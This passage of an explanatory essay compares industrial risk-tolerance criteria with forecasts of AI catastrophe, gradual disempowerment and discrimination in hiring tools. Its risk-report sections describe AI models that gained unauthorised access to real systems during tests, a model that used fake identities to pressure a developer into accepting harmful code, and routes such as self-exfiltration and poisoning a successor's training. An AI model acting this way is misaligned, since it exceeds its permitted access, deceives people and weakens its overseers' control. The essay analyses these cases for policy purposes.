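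The Dutch limit falls with the square of the number of deaths, so the tolerated frequency drops by a factor of 100 between 10 and 100 deaths, and by another factor of 100 between 100 and 1,000. Writers sometimes call this decline exponential, but an exponential curve with the same first drop would fall much faster, by a factor of 10<sup>20</sup> over the second stretch.

National limits on the yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people differ by up to a factor of 10,000. Extending HSE's point at a slope of 1 gives a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year. Hong Kong's line, which also has a slope of 1, gives 1 in a million, and the Dutch line gives 1 in a billion. The comparison is rough, because a "single" activity can mean a factory, a pipeline or a railway line, but differences of definition are unlikely to explain a gap of that size. Most of it comes from choices about how high to place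 the line and how steep to make it.

### Where the numbers come from

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr proposed that regulators could infer what risks people accept from the risks they already live with, an approach known as **revealed preference**. He compared the death rates of various activities, per hour of exposure, with their economic benefits. The results suggested that people accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities such as skiing than from imposed ones such as electricity generation. He also calculated that each conventional power station of a million kilowatts caused about four deaths a year. He took this as the trade-off society had accepted between electricity and safety, and used it as a benchmark for nuclear plants.

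The British limits also treat imposed risks more strictly, but the gap between workers and the public is only a factor of ten.

The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues objected that existing risks are a poor guide to what people want. Someone may take a dangerous job because there is no other work in town, and people who started smoking in the 1930s did not know how dangerous it was. The method also tends to justify whatever level of risk a society already has.

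The alternative was to ask people directly. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, a commentary on Starr's results, mention psychometric surveys as one way to find out what risks a society will accept. In 1978, Fischhoff and colleagues surveyed 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation. They rated the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and said how much risk would be acceptable for each.

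The participants considered most of the current risks too high. Their ratings of current risk had little systematic relationship to their ratings of benefit, but the levels of risk they called acceptable rose with the benefit. Starr therefore seems to have been right that people will accept more risk for more benefit, but wrong to assume that existing risks already reflect this trade-off. The sample was small and unrepresentative, so the result is better evidence against Starr's assumption than for any particular limit.

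The participants also rated nine qualities of each risk, including whether people ran it voluntarily. The ratings varied mainly along two dimensions, which Slovic's later work called dread and unfamiliarity, and both helped to predict how much risk people would accept for a given benefit. This complicates Starr's finding about imposed risks. A nuclear plant is imposed on its neighbours, but it is also unfamiliar, frightening and capable of killing many people at once, and any of these qualities might explain why people want it to be safer. *Facts and Fears* (2009), a summary of a 1980 study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, presents Starr's claim as a hypothesis that may need revision.

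Regulators base many limits on the earlier safety records of other industries. The consultancy Risktec reports that HSE set its limit for workers at 1 in 1,000 because this was close to the risk that people in the most dangerous jobs already faced.

Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that each failure which would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Regulators started from the accident record, which showed about one serious accident per million flight-hours. Roughly a tenth of those accidents were due to faults in the aircraft's systems, which made one per ten million flight-hours. The regulators then assumed that a plane has about 100 possible failures of this kind and divided that rate equally among them.

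Regulators who copy a numerical risk limit must also copy its units. In the United States, nuclear operators must show that the risk of damage to a reactor core is below 1 in 10,000 a year, according to Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*. A year has 8,760 hours, so this is about 1 in 88 million per hour. The aviation limit of 1 in a billion per hour is therefore about 11 times stricter, not 100,000 times, as it would seem if the units were ignored. The comparison is still imperfect, because the aviation limit covers one type of aircraft failure while the nuclear limit covers every cause of core damage, and a damaged core may not kill anyone if the radiation stays inside the building. The paper also reports a separate American limit of 1 in a million a year for a large release of radioactive material.

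A regulator can also use cost-benefit analysis, tightening safety until the next improvement would cost more than it is worth. This makes the trade-off explicit, but the result depends on the value the regulator puts on preventing a death. HSE doubled its usual value of £1 million for deaths from cancer because it believed people would pay more to avoid them.

HSE also discounted future benefits by 6 per cent a year, while raising the value it placed on safety by 4 per cent a year as people grew richer. At those rates, preventing a death 50 years from now is worth only about £390,000 today. HSE warned that these assumptions may need re-examining for effects far in the future.

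The cost of prevention can also lead HSE to treat two people with the same risk differently. Suppose a house near a chemical plant exposes its occupant to a yearly risk of death of 1 in 50,000. If the house already exists, the risk may be tolerable because it is below the 1 in 10,000 limit. If a developer wants to build the house as part of a significant new estate, HSE advises the planners to refuse because the risk exceeds its 1 in 100,000 threshold for new housing. HSE justifies this difference by arguing that not building houses is relatively cheap, while making an existing site safer is expensive.

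### Is one large accident worse than many small ones?

A slope of 2 treats 1,000 deaths in one explosion as much worse than 1,000 deaths in separate car crashes. Some extra weight is justified because a disaster can overwhelm hospitals, leave a town without its teachers and nurses, and destroy trust in an industry. The consultancy TÜV Rheinland adds in *Societal risk criteria* that a steep line favours designs with less potential to kill many people.

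The objection to giving large accidents extra weight is that each victim loses the same amount, however many others die on the same day. Money spent on preventing large accidents is not available for preventing small ones, so the extra weight can lead to more deaths. Suppose a regulator can either remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of an explosion that would kill 1,000 people, or prevent 50 separate deaths. The first option saves one life on average and the second saves 50. But if the regulator weights accidents by the square of the number of deaths, as a slope of 2 implies, the first option scores 1,000 and the second scores 50.

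*Risk Within Reason* argues more broadly that society overreacts to unlikely but striking risks, and to new technologies whose dangers are hard to estimate, while doing too little about the risks from cars and diet. Slovic and others have replied that the public is not simply ignorant or irrational. People care about whether a risk is fair, whether they chose it and how well anyone understands it, none of which is captured by a count of expected deaths.

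Unfairness and lack of consent justify a stricter limit at every number of deaths, but not a steeper line, because a company can impose a risk on ten people as unfairly as on ten thousand. The best case for a steeper line is the further damage that disasters cause. How much extra weight this damage deserves is partly a factual question, and the argument does not show that squaring the number of deaths gives the right answer.

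Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that FN‐lines, whatever their slope, can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions.

The unreasonable decisions arise because the test depends only on the point where a site's risk is highest relative to the line. On a line with a slope of 1 through HSE's point, the limit at 10 deaths is 1 in 1,000 a year. A plant fails if its only possible accident would kill 10 people and has a yearly chance of 1 in 900. A second plant could have accidents of every size up to 1,000 deaths, each exactly as often as the line allows. It passes, even though it would kill nearly seven times as many people as the first in an average year.

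Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, show the inconsistency with deliberately high numbers. They use a line that tolerates 1/N accidents a year. One system has an accident that kills 10 people once every ten years, and another has an accident that kills 100 people once a century. Both are exactly on the line, so each is just tolerable, and the pair should be too.

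Together, however, the two systems have 0.11 accidents a year that kill 10 or more people. The pair fails if it has to meet the original limit of 0.1, but passes, at 55 per cent of the limit, if it gets the allowance of both systems, 0.2. The result depends on which limit is used, even though the risk from each system is the same.

The same thing can happen under HSE's criterion. Suppose two neighbouring chemical companies each have a 1 in 6,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 50 people. Both are within the limit of 1 in 5,000. If one company buys the other and HSE assesses the combined site as a whole, the chance is about 1 in 3,000, which is intolerable. A company with an intolerable site could also meet the criterion by splitting the site in two.

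Evans and Verlander prefer to minimise expected disutility, the average harm from accidents. A regulator would score each size of accident by how bad it is, multiply each score by the accident's frequency, and add up the results. Regulators can add scores for separate sites without contradiction, and can give disasters higher scores if they are especially worried about them. This answers the objection about inconsistency, but someone still has to choose the scores and the highest tolerable total. The wider dispute between expected value and precaution is partly about whether average harm is the right guide for catastrophes at all.

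HSE knew that F-N curves had drawbacks but kept using them because there were few alternatives. The curves are still useful for showing which sizes of accident contribute most to a site's risk, but they are much less reliable as a test of whether that risk is tolerable.

### What the numbers need in order to work

HSE's numerical boundaries cover only risks of death. It has other standards for harms such as asthma and dermatitis, mostly limits on exposure to particular substances. Even deaths are hard to add up when people care about more than their number. HSE found no generally agreed weights for the death of a child compared with that of an elderly person, for a death from a dreaded cause, or for irreversible effects on future generations.

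Public concern can also lead regulators to impose stricter controls than the number of deaths alone would justify. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for companies that run adventure activities, although the historical risk of death was low. Consultation had shown that the public expected a very high standard of care from these companies.

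An F-N curve records how many people die in each accident, so it misses harm that builds up gradually. According to HSE's figures, the yearly risk of lung cancer from radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in houses, was 1 in 29,000 in England, or about 1,700 deaths a year. The criterion for large accidents would not have counted any of these deaths, because no single event killed 50 people. A limit on individual risk can still cover radon, because the harm is death and scientists can estimate each person's chance of it.

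Regulators can count road deaths, but nobody can observe an aircraft system for a billion hours to see whether it is safe enough, so engineers have to calculate the risk from the failure rates of its parts. If a plane has three independent backups and each fails once in 1,000 flight-hours, all three should fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. But if a single fault, such as contaminated fuel, can disable all three and occurs once in a million hours, the true risk is about 1,000 times higher than calculated.

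When the uncertainty is too great for a reliable estimate, HSE uses credible scenarios, which can range from the most likely bad outcome to the worst possible one. If scientists suspect that a chemical causes cancer, for example, HSE can assume that it does and impose very strict controls. This gives HSE a basis for acting, but the result depends on which scenario it chose.

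## What would those criteria demand of loss of control?

Nobody drew F-N lines with AI in mind, but extending one is simple arithmetic. Forecasters often define a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, which today would mean about 800 million people. A line with a slope of 1 through HSE's point of 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year has a C of 0.01. Its limit at 800 million deaths is:

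F(800 million) = 0.01 / 800,000,000 = 1.25 × 10<sup>−11</sup> a year

This is 1.25 in 100 billion, or once in 80 billion years, almost six times the age of the universe. On the Dutch line, which has a slope of 2 and a C of 0.001, the limit is about 1.6 × 10<sup>−21</sup>, or once in 640 quintillion years. (A quintillion is a 1 followed by 18 zeros.)

### What forecasters expect

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity. The participants included superforecasters, who had done well in earlier forecasting contests, and specialists in particular risks. The median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe of this size by 2100 was 2.13 per cent among superforecasters and 12 per cent among specialists.

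The institute asked a newer panel a similar question in May and June 2026. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress is slow and AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. The estimate rises to 10 per cent if progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

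F-N limits are yearly, so the forecasts need converting. If the yearly chance p stays constant, a total chance of P over T years gives:

p = 1 − (1 − P)<sup>1/T</sup>

Over the 74.5 years from mid-2026 to the end of 2100, a 2 per cent risk works out at about 1 in 3,700 a year and a 10 per cent risk at about 1 in 700. The two forecasts from 2022 work out at about 1 in 3,600 and 1 in 600. These figures assume a constant rate, but the panel's rapid-progress forecasts for earlier dates imply roughly 1 in 450 a year up to 2030 and 1 in 900 a year after 2050.

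The table compares the 2026 forecasts with both F-N lines and with HSE's limits on individual risk for members of the public. The last two rows assume that the catastrophe kills a random tenth of humanity, so each person's yearly risk is a tenth of the yearly chance of the catastrophe.

| Criterion | Highest yearly chance of catastrophe | Slow progress (1 in 3,700) | Rapid progress (1 in 700) |
|---|---|---|---|
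| **Dutch line** | 1 in 640 quintillion | 170 quadrillion times too high | 900 quadrillion times too high |
| **Slope 1 through HSE's point** | 1 in 80 billion | 22 million times too high | 110 million times too high |
| **Individual risk: broadly acceptable** | 1 in 100,000 | 27 times too high | 140 times too high |
| **Individual risk: upper limit** | 1 in 1,000 | Within the limit | 1.4 times too high |

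The choice of criterion matters far more than the choice of forecast. Under slow progress, each person's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe is about 1 in 37,000 a year, which is in HSE's middle band and lower than the risk from British traffic when HSE was writing. But HSE also considers societal risk, and a hazard must pass both tests. If the catastrophe killed everyone, each person's risk would be ten times higher and over the limit in both scenarios.

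The forecasts are also an imperfect measure of loss of control. The panel's question covered AI catastrophes in general, which could include a war fought with autonomous weapons or a terrorist's AI-designed virus. It left out any loss of control in which people permanently lose power over their future but stay alive. Nobody knows whether, on balance, the forecasts overstate or understate the risk of loss of control. But even if loss of control made up only a thousandth of the slow-progress forecast, that share would be about 20,000 times the limit on the slope-1 line.

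Some estimates are much higher. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, or about 1 in 190 a year. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods.

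### Why the gap does not settle the matter

The risk of natural catastrophe also exceeds the limit on the slope-1 line. The superforecasters of 2022 put the chance of a catastrophe from natural causes other than disease at 0.05 per cent by 2100. That is about 1 in 160,000 a year, or 500,000 times the limit. A regulator could reply that nobody chooses to create natural hazards. But HSE defended its own lowest boundary partly by comparing it with the risks people already face, and by that reasoning a limit so far below the natural background is hard to justify.

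The lines were never meant for death tolls this high. HSE based its point, at 50 deaths, on Canvey Island alone, and 800 million deaths is 16 million times as many. That far from the point, the limit depends almost entirely on the line's slope. The Dutch line is 500 times stricter than the slope-1 line at 50 deaths and 8 billion times stricter at 800 million.

Near the lower end, where regulators do use these lines, AI looks more like an ordinary hazardous industry. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. This is about 1 in 25 a year, or 200 times HSE's limit for a single site. Together, 200 chemical works at that limit would produce the same rate.

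The gap arises because forecasters expect the chance of an AI disaster to fall only slowly as its size increases. Between 50 deaths and 800 million, the slope-1 limit falls by a factor of 16 million, while the panel's forecasts fall by a factor of about 150 under slow progress and 30 under rapid progress. A chemical plant can kill only the people within reach of its explosion or gas cloud, but software that runs worldwide has no such boundary.

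A more basic problem is that no AI system has ever caused a catastrophe of this kind, so there are no frequencies to use and the forecasts are expert opinions. A developer also could not demonstrate a risk as low as 1 in 80 billion, because its argument might contain a mistake. Suppose a developer calculates that figure, but there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the calculation rests on a false assumption. If the true yearly risk in that case is 1 in 1,000, the overall risk is about 1 in 10 million, even if the rest of the work is sound.

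However, an F-N curve counts only the people killed, while extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. The slope-1 line may therefore be too lenient for someone who gives those generations full weight.

The extrapolated limits are therefore of little use as limits. The comparison with individual risk is harder to dismiss, because it does not depend on extrapolating from 50 deaths to 800 million. If progress is rapid and the panel is roughly right, the individual risk exceeds the most lenient limit HSE applies to the public.

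### Estimating the risk from its parts

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith built up an estimate for AI much as aircraft engineers do for rare failures. Carlsmith split the route to disaster by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

- Building AI that can plan strategically and outperform people at important tasks becomes possible and affordable: 65 per cent.
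- People have strong incentives to build it: 80 per cent.
- Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but are still attractive to deploy: 40 per cent.
- Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage: 65 per cent.
- The problem grows until humanity permanently loses power: 40 per cent.
- This amounts to an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential: 95 per cent.

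Multiplying the six gives about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

Critics say such models give false precision. An engineer can test a thousand valves and count the failures, but each of Carlsmith's inputs is a judgement. Raising all six by 10 percentage points (and capping the last at 100) gives a final estimate of 13 per cent, while lowering them by 10 points gives 1.6 per cent. The structure can also mislead, because a long chain of steps tends to produce a low estimate and leaves out any disaster that takes a different route.

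Such a model is still useful because it shows where people disagree. Two experts whose totals are 1 and 20 per cent may differ mainly about the third step, which researchers can investigate. An eightfold range is too wide for deciding whether a particular safeguard is worth its cost, but it is narrow compared with the gaps in the table. The objection is therefore a good reason not to write the model's output into a regulation as a limit, but not a good reason to ignore it. Developers could also borrow more systematic methods from nuclear power and aviation. Ziosi and colleagues cite two proposals of this kind, but find that the use of established risk methods in frontier AI is still comparatively limited.

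### What companies mean by "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses a model with a similar structure but with words in place of numbers. The 186-page document, published in August, assesses the danger from misalignment, which roughly means an AI system acting on reasoning that its developer or any reasonable person would object to. Anthropic defines this risk as the total catastrophic harm to be expected after safeguards have done their work. For each kind of misalignment, it is the product of three factors:

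expected harm = chance that the misalignment occurs × harm it would then cause × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The main ratings are as follows.

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's rating of the danger | Would safeguards prevent catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| **Already known** | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| **Unknown, and present in many situations** | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
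| **Unknown, and present only in particular contexts** | Expected harm is low | Likely |

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that these claims imply a "very low" risk, but that Anthropic chose "low" because it was uncertain. Earlier, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had rated the risk from the models of summer 2025 "very low, but not fully negligible". The report before August's still rated the risk "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a personal blog.

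"Low" could mean very different things under HSE's criteria. Suppose the chance of hidden, widespread misalignment is 1 in 100, safeguards fail to stop it 40 per cent of the time, and it then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 800 million people within the year. The yearly chance of catastrophe is then 4 in a million. Each person's risk is 0.4 in a million, which HSE would call broadly acceptable, but the chance of catastrophe is 320,000 times the limit set by the slope-1 line.

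METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This reason will weaken as the models become more capable.

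Jurkovic and colleagues were much harsher about the method. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's approach would detect a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring looked weaker than the published evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions.

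METR reached similar conclusions about automated R&D, the danger that AI takes over research and speeds it up beyond what society can manage. In May, METR (2026) agreed that this risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence for this inadequate. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted a rating of "low" for the models of mid-July but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

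Anthropic's argument works from a list of eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model copying itself to outside computers or poisoning its successor's training data. Mowshowitz objects that ruling out these routes does not rule out ones nobody has thought of. Much of the argument also assumes that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour. Mowshowitz doubts this because the company had failed to notice that models in about 141,000 test runs might have had access to the open internet.

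Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in some of those runs, the models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. In three cases they gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic later found a fourth case, then searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which the model used false identities to pressure a real developer to accept harmful code.

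These cases are evidence of misbehaviour short of catastrophe, but they are not enough to calculate the missing frequencies. The rate depends on which runs count as an opportunity to misbehave. Three cases in 141,000 runs is 1 in 47,000, while four in 481 million is 1 in 120 million. Nobody knows how many such break-ins to expect for each catastrophe, or whether break-ins lead to catastrophe at all.

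Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, thinks it is too early to check companies' claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and says the claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence so that other scientists can judge it.

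In Anthropic's favour, an invented probability would have been no more informative than a word, and might have looked more scientific than it was. The company also published its reasoning claim by claim, which gave critics specific points to dispute. Despite the objections, Mowshowitz welcomed the report because it disclosed alarming information that Anthropic could have withheld. But a regulator cannot enforce "low", because if two companies both use the word, nobody can tell whether they are running the same risk.

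### Losing control a little at a time

The calculations so far treat loss of control as an event with a date and a death toll. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh disputes this picture in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). In the decisive type, a very powerful AI system causes an abrupt catastrophe. In the accumulative type, many smaller harms weaken society until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived. Kasirzadeh's example combines manipulation, security threats, surveillance, declining trust, economic disruption and violations of rights.

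A standard applied to one event at a time could miss this kind of risk. Suppose a major cyberattack on power grids happens once in ten years and, in a healthy society, 1 in 10,000 such attacks leads to general collapse. The yearly chance of collapse is then 1 in 100,000. If years of lost trust and weakened institutions raise the proportion to 1 in 100, the yearly chance rises to 1 in 1,000, even though attacks are no more frequent.

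*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose control gradually, without a sudden catastrophe. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI does more of the work, that dependence weakens. A government that raises most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated or content, much as some oil-rich states can ignore their citizens because they don't need to tax them. Citizens could still vote, but they would have less bargaining power.

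This can happen without any AI system rebelling. Each employer who replaces a worker with AI and each official who delegates a decision to it may be acting sensibly, and anyone who refuses may lose out to a competitor. The paper argues that the changes reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence the laws that might have protected those workers. The result could be a permanent loss of human influence, which an F-N curve would not show if nobody died along the way, because it counts only deaths.

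The 2026 forecasting panel considered one harm of roughly this kind. The median expert gave about a 25 per cent chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. When the forecast did not assume rapid progress, the median expert expected little change in the number of authoritarian states. Experts who expected more authoritarian states argued that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression.

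One objection is that slow harm gives people time to react. Voters can demand new laws, and employers can take back decisions they have delegated. Some of the panel's forecasters similarly expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before a sudden catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the process weakens people's ability to correct it, because those who have lost their economic importance may find it harder to make governments listen. This is plausible, but it depends on how fast people lose influence compared with how fast they notice, and nobody has measured either.

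Another reply is that small harms may not add up, because societies also repair damage. AI could help them do so, for instance by finding security flaws before attackers do or helping citizens understand what their government is doing. Kasirzadeh's argument holds only if damage outpaces repair. The argument by Kulveit and colleagues likewise holds only if competition is strong enough to prevent people from using well-behaved AI systems to protect their own position. Both papers describe mechanisms that could lead to disaster, but neither estimates how likely that is.

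It is also debatable whether a gradual decline counts as loss of control in the narrow sense while people can still reverse it. A hospital that lets AI allocate its beds can go back to human managers if it still employs some who can do the job. Once the last of them has retired, going back becomes much harder, even though the AI system has not changed. A test of the model before release could not detect that difference, so a standard for gradual loss of control would have to examine the institutions that use AI as well as the models.

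## How much discrimination can a standard tolerate, and can rights be traded off?

Discrimination already builds up gradually, with no single event to mark it, as some people fear loss of control will. Suppose a hiring tool screens 3 million people from a disadvantaged group every year and passes 48 per cent of them to interview, compared with 50 per cent of equally qualified applicants from outside the group. At the higher rate, 60,000 more people in the group would get interviews each year. This harm is nearly certain, because chance would change the number interviewed by more than about 1,700 in only one year out of twenty.

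An F-N curve for this tool would be empty, since nobody dies. Counting lost interviews instead of deaths doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to decide what counts as one event. The same lost interviews could be counted as 60,000 events a year with one victim each, or as one event a year with 60,000 victims. On a line with a slope of 2, the second count puts the tool 60,000 times further over the limit than the first.

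Cost-benefit analysis can also miss the harm of discrimination. An explosion destroys lives and property, whereas discrimination mostly moves opportunities from one group to another. If employers hold the same number of interviews whether or not they discriminate, each interview that one applicant loses goes to someone equally qualified, and the gains and losses roughly cancel out in a total for society as a whole.

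### Measuring the gap

The best-known test is the American **four-fifths rule**, from federal guidelines issued in 1978. An agency divides a group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group, and generally regards a result below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The hiring tool scores 0.96 and passes easily. The table compares it with three other invented cases.

| Case | Selection rates | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | Interviews lost |
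|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The hiring tool, 3 million people** | 50% and 48% | 0.96 | Passes | 60,000 |
| **Same tool, more selective jobs** | 5% and 3% | 0.60 | Fails | 60,000 |
| **Same tool, much larger gap** | 50% and 40% | 0.80 | Passes | 300,000 |
| **A small firm, 100 people** | 50% and 35% | 0.70 | Fails | 15 |

The ratio ignores how many people a tool affects, so it can clear a tool that deprives 300,000 people of an interview and flag a firm that deprives 15 people of one. But the guidelines state that smaller differences can also count as adverse impact if they are both statistically and practically significant, so they do not treat 0.8 as a permitted quota.

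A limit on the number of people affected would have the opposite fault. A tool with a gap of only a tenth of a percentage point would deny interviews to 3,000 out of 3 million people, more than a bigoted employer with 500 applicants could turn away. The vendor could also get under the limit by selling the tool as several products, much as a chemical company could split a site in two.

A third measure compares **error rates**, such as the share of qualified people whom the tool wrongly rejects. It can conflict with the selection-rate ratio. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and 500 of the men and 400 of the women are qualified, perhaps because employers gave fewer women the relevant training. The tool passes 80 per cent of qualified applicants and 20 per cent of unqualified ones, whatever their sex, so its error rates are equal. But it passes 50 per cent of the men and 44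 per cent of the women. To equalise these pass rates, it would have to use a lower bar for women, and the error rates would then differ.

Equal error rates can also conflict with equal accuracy among the people who pass. In this example, 80 per cent of the men who pass are qualified, but only 73 per cent of the women. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that three quantities are tied together:

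share of unqualified people passed = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × t

Here p is the share of applicants who are qualified, v is the share of passed applicants who are qualified, and t is the share of qualified applicants who pass. If p differs between two groups but v and t are the same for both, the left-hand side must also differ, unless the tool passes no unqualified applicants, in which case it is zero for both groups. Better engineering can reduce the conflict, but somebody still has to choose which equality matters most. Equal error rates are a sensible choice if employers can trust their records of who was qualified, but a poor one if those records come from managers who marked women down.

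None of these measures shows whether the same people lose out every time. If ten employers each rejected 52 per cent of applicants independently, about 1 applicant in 700 would be rejected by all ten. If all ten used the same tool and it gave each applicant the same verdict every time, 52 per cent would be rejected by all ten.

### What audits have found

The 2-point gap in the example is realistic. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang, Lin and Tai had five models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs. They randomly assigned names that signalled each applicant's race and sex, so any systematic difference in scores between groups came from the names, not from experience or education. The models gave women higher scores than comparable men, but Black men lower ones. With a suitable cut-off score, the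 differences would change an applicant's probability of being hired by roughly 1 to 3 percentage points, equivalent to 30,000 to 90,000 people among 3 million applicants.

The direction of the bias can change with the test. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) gave models more of the details a real employer would supply, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent. The models then favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points. Instructions to avoid bias, which had worked in simpler tests, did not reliably remove the gaps. Editing the models' internal representations of race and sex left gaps that were typically less than 1 point and always less than 2.5.

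Companies have since replaced most of the models in both studies, so we can learn little from the figures about products now on sale. But the studies show that a developer can't assume in advance which group a model will disadvantage, and that passing a simplified test is weak evidence about a real hiring process. A threshold therefore has to limit discrimination against either group, and an auditor has to test the tool with the instructions employers actually give it.

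### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

A small difference in how a system treats people can do great damage if the consequences of being selected are severe. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring model to choose which childcare benefit applications its staff should check for errors and fraud. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model gave people without Dutch nationality higher risk scores. The staff received no explanation of why the model had selected a family.

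Being picked for a check is only a minor inconvenience, but the authority treated the rules as all or nothing. A missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could mean a family had to repay a whole year's benefit or more, often tens of thousands of euros. The authority wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters and refused them payment plans. Families lost homes and jobs. This went on for years, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. The Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

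The model was only one cause of the scandal, since investigators had also targeted whole groups of parents without it. That makes the scandal a better guide to setting a standard. A test of the model could have found the effect of nationality, but not how much harm a high score would do, because that depended on the repayment rules. A model that wrongly selects 1,000 extra families does €100,000 of damage if each wrong selection costs a family €100, and €30 million if it costs €30,000.

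### A ratio between 0.8 and 1.2

Raman and colleagues recommend a threshold for discrimination, though they don't draw a firm line. A model crosses the threshold if its results in bias tests exceed "acceptable industry standards for fairness metrics" and this leads to a substantial disparity in outcomes or effectiveness. They also want regular audits that compare outcome rates between demographic groups. They suggest that a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 typically indicates little disparity, provided that auditors also examine combinations of characteristics. They propose a scale for the size of the groups, from "micro" (under 500 people) to "large-scale" (over 5,000).

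The condition about combinations is a good one because disparities can cancel out when race and sex are tested separately. Suppose a tool passes 60 per cent of white men and Black women, but 40 per cent of Black men and white women, with equal numbers in each group. The ratio of pass rates is 1 for race and 1 for sex, yet Black men pass only two-thirds as often as white men.

The band itself works less well. Group size affects how auditors describe a disparity, but it does not narrow the band. The hiring tool's ratio of 0.96 is comfortably inside, even though the group it disadvantages is 600 times the size at which a group counts as large-scale. The band is also lopsided, so the verdict can depend on which group's rate the auditor divides by the other's. If women pass at 40 per cent and men at 50 per cent, dividing the women's rate by the men's gives 0.8, which is just inside the band, but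 dividing the men's rate by the women's gives 1.25, which is outside.

Relying on industry standards is also a weakness, because if every vendor's tool has a 10-point gap, that gap is the standard. Raman and colleagues themselves argue that governments cannot leave companies to set risk tolerances on their own.

In their defence, they were looking for the point at which discrimination becomes intolerable, and a tool that stays short of that point is not necessarily acceptable. Read this way, 0.8 resembles the top boundary in HSE's scheme, and developers whose tools meet it would still have to reduce any remaining gap as far as practicable. This would be better than a bare pass mark, but it also creates a middle band of discrimination that a company may tolerate while working to reduce it, and many lawyers deny that such a band can exist.

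### Can a risk to a right be acceptable?

The EU's AI Act comes close to creating a standard for tolerable discrimination. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models no longer includes discrimination among the risks that developers must always assess, but hiring tools fall under the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems. Article 9 requires the makers of these systems to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to reduce them as far as is technically feasible through design and development. Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". These rules have been postponed and will apply to hiring tools from December 2027.

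Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act*, doubt that a software company can make this judgement. The Act uses the standard definition of risk, which is familiar for injuries, but Smuha and Yeung ask what a "risk to fundamental rights" is, how anyone should assess it, and how a company would know when it had reduced that risk enough. In most cases the company answers these questions itself, then declares that its system complies and puts it on sale. No independent body checks the system first, except for certain biometric systems.

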